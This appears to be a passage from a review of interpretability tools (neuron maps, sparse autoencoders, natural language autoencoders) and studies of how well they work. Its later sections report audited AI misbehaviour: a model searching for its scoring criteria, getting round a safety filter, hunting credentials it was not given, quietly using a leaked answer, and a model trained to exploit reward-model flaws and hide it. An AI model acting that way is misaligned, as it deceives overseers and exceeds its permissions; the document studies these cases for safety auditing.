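- **Simulation:** a model predicted the neuron's strong activations from the description. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
- **Writing:** a model wrote texts from the descriptions that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

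The 95% result is the least informative of these. Random text makes detection easy, as the "stop" example showed, and labels for the soft-frozen SAE scored 87% on a similar test. Simulation is a much better test because a description has to capture what the model's predictions depend on, but it applies only to strong activations, so it provides little evidence about weaker ones.

Replying in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model and leave out a shared expert that processes every token. When that expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. For 23 open models, inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

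| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. For each token, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer across its 62 layers, while many SAE dictionaries have fewer than 200 active features. The comparison is rough, since SAEs also make predictions worse and usually describe the residual stream. Still, a map showing every neuron the model needs would be unreadable, so a readable one would have to rank neurons by their influence on a particular output and hide most of them.

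inneratom-ai also ran a useful control on two other mixture-of-experts models. Each expert sees only the tokens that the router sends to it, which could make its neurons look selective. When a simple clustering method grouped the tokens instead, neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent order came from sorting the tokens. Whether this also applies to Goodfire's model is unknown, because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

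#### What a neuron adds to the model's state

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines neurons by their effect on the model's output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to read which words these vectors make the model more likely to say. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

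This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron in layer 28 promotes the output "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for questions about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic because these inputs are so unrelated, but its effect on the output is simple. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

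Anthropic researchers don't all share this picture. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson started from the premise that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, depending on the context. As a possible compromise, Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition exists in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream has a greater need to compress information, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, a map of neurons could be readable, but SAEs would still be useful for the stream that the neurons read from.

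### Does the choice of text decide the answer?

Any claim that a unit has one role depends on the texts used to look for others. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this objection to Goodfire's work and asks which prompts and documents the results come from. Researchers want to understand models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a good account of ordinary text may not be enough. The post suggests testing several kinds of unusual text:

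- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- strings of random words, and "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers give special weight in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It is reasonable to worry that neurons become harder to read on such texts, though the post doesn't show that they do. BERT's neurons seemed to change meaning from one text collection to another. The texts written from Goodfire's descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than 10 billion tokens of existing text had, so even a very large sample can miss a neuron's strongest triggers.

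testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard for any explanation, which is whether it helps to predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. An accurate "coffee" label in a random Pythia model would fail this standard.

Looking at outputs avoids part of the dataset problem, because the direction in which a neuron or SAE feature writes is the same whatever the text. Researchers still need texts to find out when a neuron or feature fires, and they can miss rare uses of either.

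### Which errors would a neuron map share?

A neuron map would not depend on a choice of dictionary or on an SAE's training seed, because the model's neurons are fixed. It would also have no SAE reconstruction error. But it would leave out the information that attention moves between tokens, so an unlit map still wouldn't show that a concept is absent.

Label errors would carry over almost unchanged to a map of plain neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) select neurons partly from their top activating passages and automated descriptions, the same sources that produced "Constellation" for a feature that probably detects "const". They also use the words each neuron promotes, which would help with cases like "John". At spotting harmful text, the selected neurons mostly beat searches by keyword or similarity but fell short of classifiers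 trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods. The labels are therefore good enough for some practical uses, even if many are incomplete.

Deciding which neurons are lit would be harder than with SAE features, because a modern neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero and the display would need a cutoff. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. With those cutoffs, every neuron would be lit on 6% of tokens, far more often than most SAE features. The display would also need separate labels for positive and negative activations. The "John" neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, so a map that showed only positive activations would leave it dark for both the password tool and the Gospel.

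Positions and lines on a map of neurons would be no more reliable than on a map of features, because UMAP distorts distances in both. Activation would be somewhat better evidence of what the model uses, since a neuron's output is part of the model's own computation, while an SAE feature belongs to an approximation of it. But an active neuron may still make no difference to the answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so switching off one may have no visible effect even if it helps the model recall the fact.

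## Do people read these displays correctly, and what have they helped to find?

An accurate label can still give its reader the wrong idea, and few studies seem to have tested whether this happens. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict from labels what would activate a feature. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) and *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) mainly asked users what they thought of a tool.

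| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggust and colleagues | 24 AI experts | Write phrases that would and would not activate a feature, given its label | Ordinary labels against structured ones | Structured labels did as well or better on 9 of 12 features |
| Li and colleagues | 12 computer science students with some experience of language model research | Find the feature closest to "negative emotions", then explore freely | None | Average ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 |
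| Kerrigan and colleagues | 5 PhD students working on interpretability or explainability | Explore a news classifier for 30 minutes | None | Average usability score of 79 out of 100 |

### Experts misread accurate labels

Semantic regexes are labels in a small formal language, modelled on the search patterns that programmers call regular expressions. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches any form of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category. A label can combine these or restrict them to a context, such as politics. Ordinary labels leave open which kind of match they mean, but this format makes the explainer choose. For the feature labelled "cats" that fired on "cataracts", it would have to choose between the letters "cat", any form of the word "cat", and the whole category of cats, though it could still choose wrongly.

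Participants wrote three phrases they expected to activate a feature and one near miss they expected not to. Their score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the near miss's activation, so the study measured accuracy as well as opinion. The features came from GPT-2 small, and the researchers picked ones with accurate labels in both formats.

Some participants still made mistakes. One feature fires on "expected to", and its ordinary label added that people often use the phrase to predict future events. One participant's near miss mentioned the phrase without predicting anything, and the feature fired strongly. Another feature's label described times in the "p.m." format, but a participant wrote about the evening without using "p.m." The structured labels for both features specified the words that mattered.

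Short labels could mislead too. One feature activates on days of the week within full sentences, but its structured label mentioned only days of the week. Many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The longer, ordinary label led participants to write longer phrases, which activated it more strongly.

Nine out of 12 is weak evidence that structured labels are better. If the two formats were equally good and never tied, structured labels would win on at least nine features about 7% of the time, and the nine here count any ties as wins. The misreadings are more informative, because they show experts misunderstanding correct labels. How people do with wrong labels, which are common on real displays, remains untested.

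### Users like the maps

ConceptViz starts from a concept the user types in. It shows which layers of Gemma 2 2B have features with similar labels, then uses UMAP to map one layer's 16,384 features by the text of their labels. Users can test a feature on their own text or steer the model with it.

Participants rated the map an average of 4.50 out of 5 for helping them understand how features are distributed. They may have overestimated their understanding, since the features' positions depend on the labels and on UMAP's distortions. Li and colleagues don't report how many participants found a suitable feature for "negative emotions", so the study provides no measure of accuracy. One participant noticed that the map sometimes failed to separate features relevant to a search from irrelevant ones.

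One useful safeguard in the tool is a chart that compares how strongly each passage activates a feature with how closely the passage matches the feature's label. In a worked example, a feature labelled as being about plants activated strongly on a passage that matched the label poorly because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature therefore seemed to respond mainly to the word itself. One participant singled out such mismatches as valuable.

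None of the three studies reports whether a label or a picture made people more confident than they should have been. Researchers could test this by giving people a correct label, a wrong label or no label, then asking them to predict whether the feature fires on new texts and to rate their confidence. Showing the same labels to some people in a plain list and to others on a map would test whether the map adds to any overconfidence.

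### Finding patterns in large collections of text

SAEfarer, the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues tested, helps users find features associated with a classifier's mistakes. Their example is a version of BERT that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. For each of 6,144 features, the tool compares the model's predictions with the correct topics across all the articles that activate the feature. Users can then rank features by, for example, how often the model mistakes a technology article for a business one.

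The rankings led participants to groups of articles with high error rates, but not to confirmed explanations. Some of the model's misclassifications seemed reasonable, but the tool showed only a few words around each firing, so participants couldn't tell whether the model or the dataset's topic label was wrong. To find out, they would have had to read the full articles, which someone could do without an SAE by going straight to the misclassified ones. The study didn't compare the two approaches, and Kerrigan and colleagues note that the rankings show correlation, not cause.

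A high error rate can also be a coincidence. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of articles and each feature fires in 10 articles. For about 79 of the 6,144 features, the classifier would then be wrong on at least 40% of those 10 articles by chance. SAEfarer shows how often each feature fires, so a careful user can discount the rare ones.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, provide better evidence that features can help with this kind of search. They run documents from any source, including other models, through Llama 3.3 70B and use Goodfire's dictionary to record each feature's highest activation in each document. This avoids a major problem with feature maps, because the text only needs to have the property that the label describes, whether or not Llama uses the feature. A person or another model can check for that property by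 reading the text.

In one test, researchers compared answers from Grok-4 and nine other models to the same 1,000 prompts. Judging by the features, Grok-4 seemed more likely to clarify ambiguous questions. A language model then checked every answer for this and found a difference of 20 percentage points. Methods that relied on language models alone found smaller differences on average. They also used seven to eight times as many tokens in comparisons between several models, and about twice as many in two simpler comparisons.

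Their most convincing example comes from the training data of Tulu 3, an open model. In a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the responses. The matching responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then tested the model on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase. It also did so in answers to some coding questions, especially those with several parts and a named character. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3, never used the phrase.

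A language model asked to look for correlations in the same data missed this one. But a simple count of repeated phrases might well have found it, because the wording was always the same. The features were probably more useful for working out which kinds of prompt triggered the phrase than for finding the phrase itself.

Features have a clearer advantage in searches for a property that isn't a fixed phrase. Jiang and colleagues searched for texts in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop. An ordinary search by meaning returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE search returned one that repeated "de la peur et" (French for "of fear and"). Across six collections of texts, the SAE search generally matched or beat the alternatives at finding texts by properties like this.

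The method still inherits its dictionary's gaps, including those left by absorption and by the harmful features that Goodfire removed.

### Features active during Claude's training

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using features to search for bad behaviour during training. The researchers listed concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), then found features for each concept by comparing matched texts with and without it. Software then flagged any transcript in which one of these features had its highest activation in the top 1% relative to a reference set.

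This produces many false alarms. If the software checked 100 unrelated features, 63% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one feature in the top 1%. Anthropic used Claude to group the flagged transcripts and remove groups in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score. In another, features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security fired as the model found a way to run commands that its tools didn't provide. The transcripts confirm what the model did, but not the motives that the labels suggest. The examples also don't show whether a language model reading the same transcripts without features would have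 caught the behaviour.

Feature labels can also lead a reader to mistakenly infer that a model believes it is doing something wrong. In one case, a safety filter had stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting in a script, so it planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text didn't mention either. But a second tool, which describes activation vectors in words, indicated that the model treated its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong.

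Steering gave more direct evidence about another feature, labelled "unsafe and risky code", which fired while the model was searching for login credentials it hadn't been given. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused to continue. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, because the model did the task by ordinary means instead. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a larger one made it rarer. An observer who sees that this feature is active therefore can't tell whether it is pushing the model towards the action or away from it.

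Sometimes reading the transcript was enough to spot the problem. In one episode, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database search and used it without saying so. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion fired, but the model had also written that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features had fired during the search, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the model found the answer by accident. This is weaker evidence than the model's own words, because features often fail to fire when what they are supposed to detect is present.

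Features were less useful for explaining where bad behaviour came from. The researchers struggled to link changes during training to particular features, partly because a feature's effects could change as training went on. In some cases, they traced the behaviour by searching the training data for key phrases or commands.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still took some reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. The filter case is a reason to be careful with such conclusions, because a model can represent an action as breaking a rule without judging it to be wrong.

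### Sentences instead of features

The tool that described the model's view of its workaround was an early form of the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector x in place of an ordinary token and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector x̂. Training tries to minimise the average of:

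‖x − x̂‖²

An SAE's loss contains the same term, but an NLA passes the information through text instead of a list of features.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers start with an easier task. Claude Opus 4.5 reads short texts and writes what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activation vectors, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the summaries. The two then train together. The reconstructor learns to match the original vector more closely, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help it do so. A penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's starting point helps keep the text readable.

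After training on the summaries, an NLA typically accounts for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activation vectors, and the final versions reach 60% to 80%. Training does not directly reward a description for being true.

#### What they found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began.

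This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found some examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in its original language. This discovery strongly and independently supports the explanation. A search for mismatched languages would probably have found the same examples, but someone would first have had to think of it.

In another test, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool for running code, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. Attribution graphs supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem and later influenced the answer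 more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only where the model reported its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model noticing the discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

NLAs also suggested that the model often suspected it was being tested without saying so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed this suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

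Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. The measure rose when they steered the model towards representations of being tested and fell when they steered the model away from them. It stayed the same or fell when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic.

The percentages are less meaningful than the comparisons. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. If each description had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, this rule would flag 22% of transcripts, so the low rate in ordinary conversations is important evidence. The rule can also miss real cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the NLA measure flagged a smaller share of transcripts than the share in which the model openly said it might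 be in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe or a follow-up question to the model might work too.

#### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and had teams try to discover it. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it on text about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit these flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

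Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the task to AI agents with different sets of tools. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the task. Their features revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

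SAEs can do better if their training data contains the secret. In separate work on auditing agents, Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the documents about the fictional study, but failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the documents.

Agents given only the text from the first stage of training, which included the fictional study, often ran an ordinary search for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. An NLA did not help them. NLAs are therefore most useful when nobody has the relevant training data or knows what to look for, and even then most attempts in this test failed.

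### How false descriptions differ from false labels

NLA descriptions can contain invented details. For a poem about a man grabbing a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a source that the passage didn't mention. The descriptions became more informative overall during training, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat.

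Most false claims were related to the text. Claims about a general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to test individual claims. All these checks used claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about what the model is thinking may follow a different pattern.

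A repeated feature label is weaker evidence than a repeated claim in an NLA's descriptions. If a feature fires on 10 tokens, its label appears 10 times because the software looks up the same words each time. If a feature labeled "References to coffee" fires on the word "coffin", the label is wrong there no matter how many times it appears. An NLA writes a new description for every token, so repetition provides some evidence for a claim. The descriptions are not fully independent, however, because the same verbalizer writes them all from vectors that share much of their context.

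A wrong SAE label is easier to investigate than an error in an NLA's output. The feature stays the same, so a user can test it on new texts to see what activates it, as with "const" and "constabulary". An NLA has no fixed unit to test in this way. It is also a full language model, so it can infer things that the activation vector doesn't contain and describe them as part of the model's state. An SAE's activations come from a simple calculation that leaves much less room for fabrication, though the model that writes the labels can still fabricate details.

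Unlike SAEs, NLAs aren't limited to a fixed list of features, so they can describe an unusual combination of ideas that no single label covers. But each description takes hundreds of tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs need less compute, so they can scan many more transcripts, and an NLA can then describe the passages that look suspicious.

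Readers may also trust an NLA too much because its descriptions can sound like quotations of the model's thoughts. In the blackmail test, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The verbalizer wrote that sentence in a style it learned from summaries in which Claude imagined what a language model would be tracking. A two-word label such as "safety test" is less likely to be mistaken for a quotation, but no study here measured whether descriptions or labels mislead people more.
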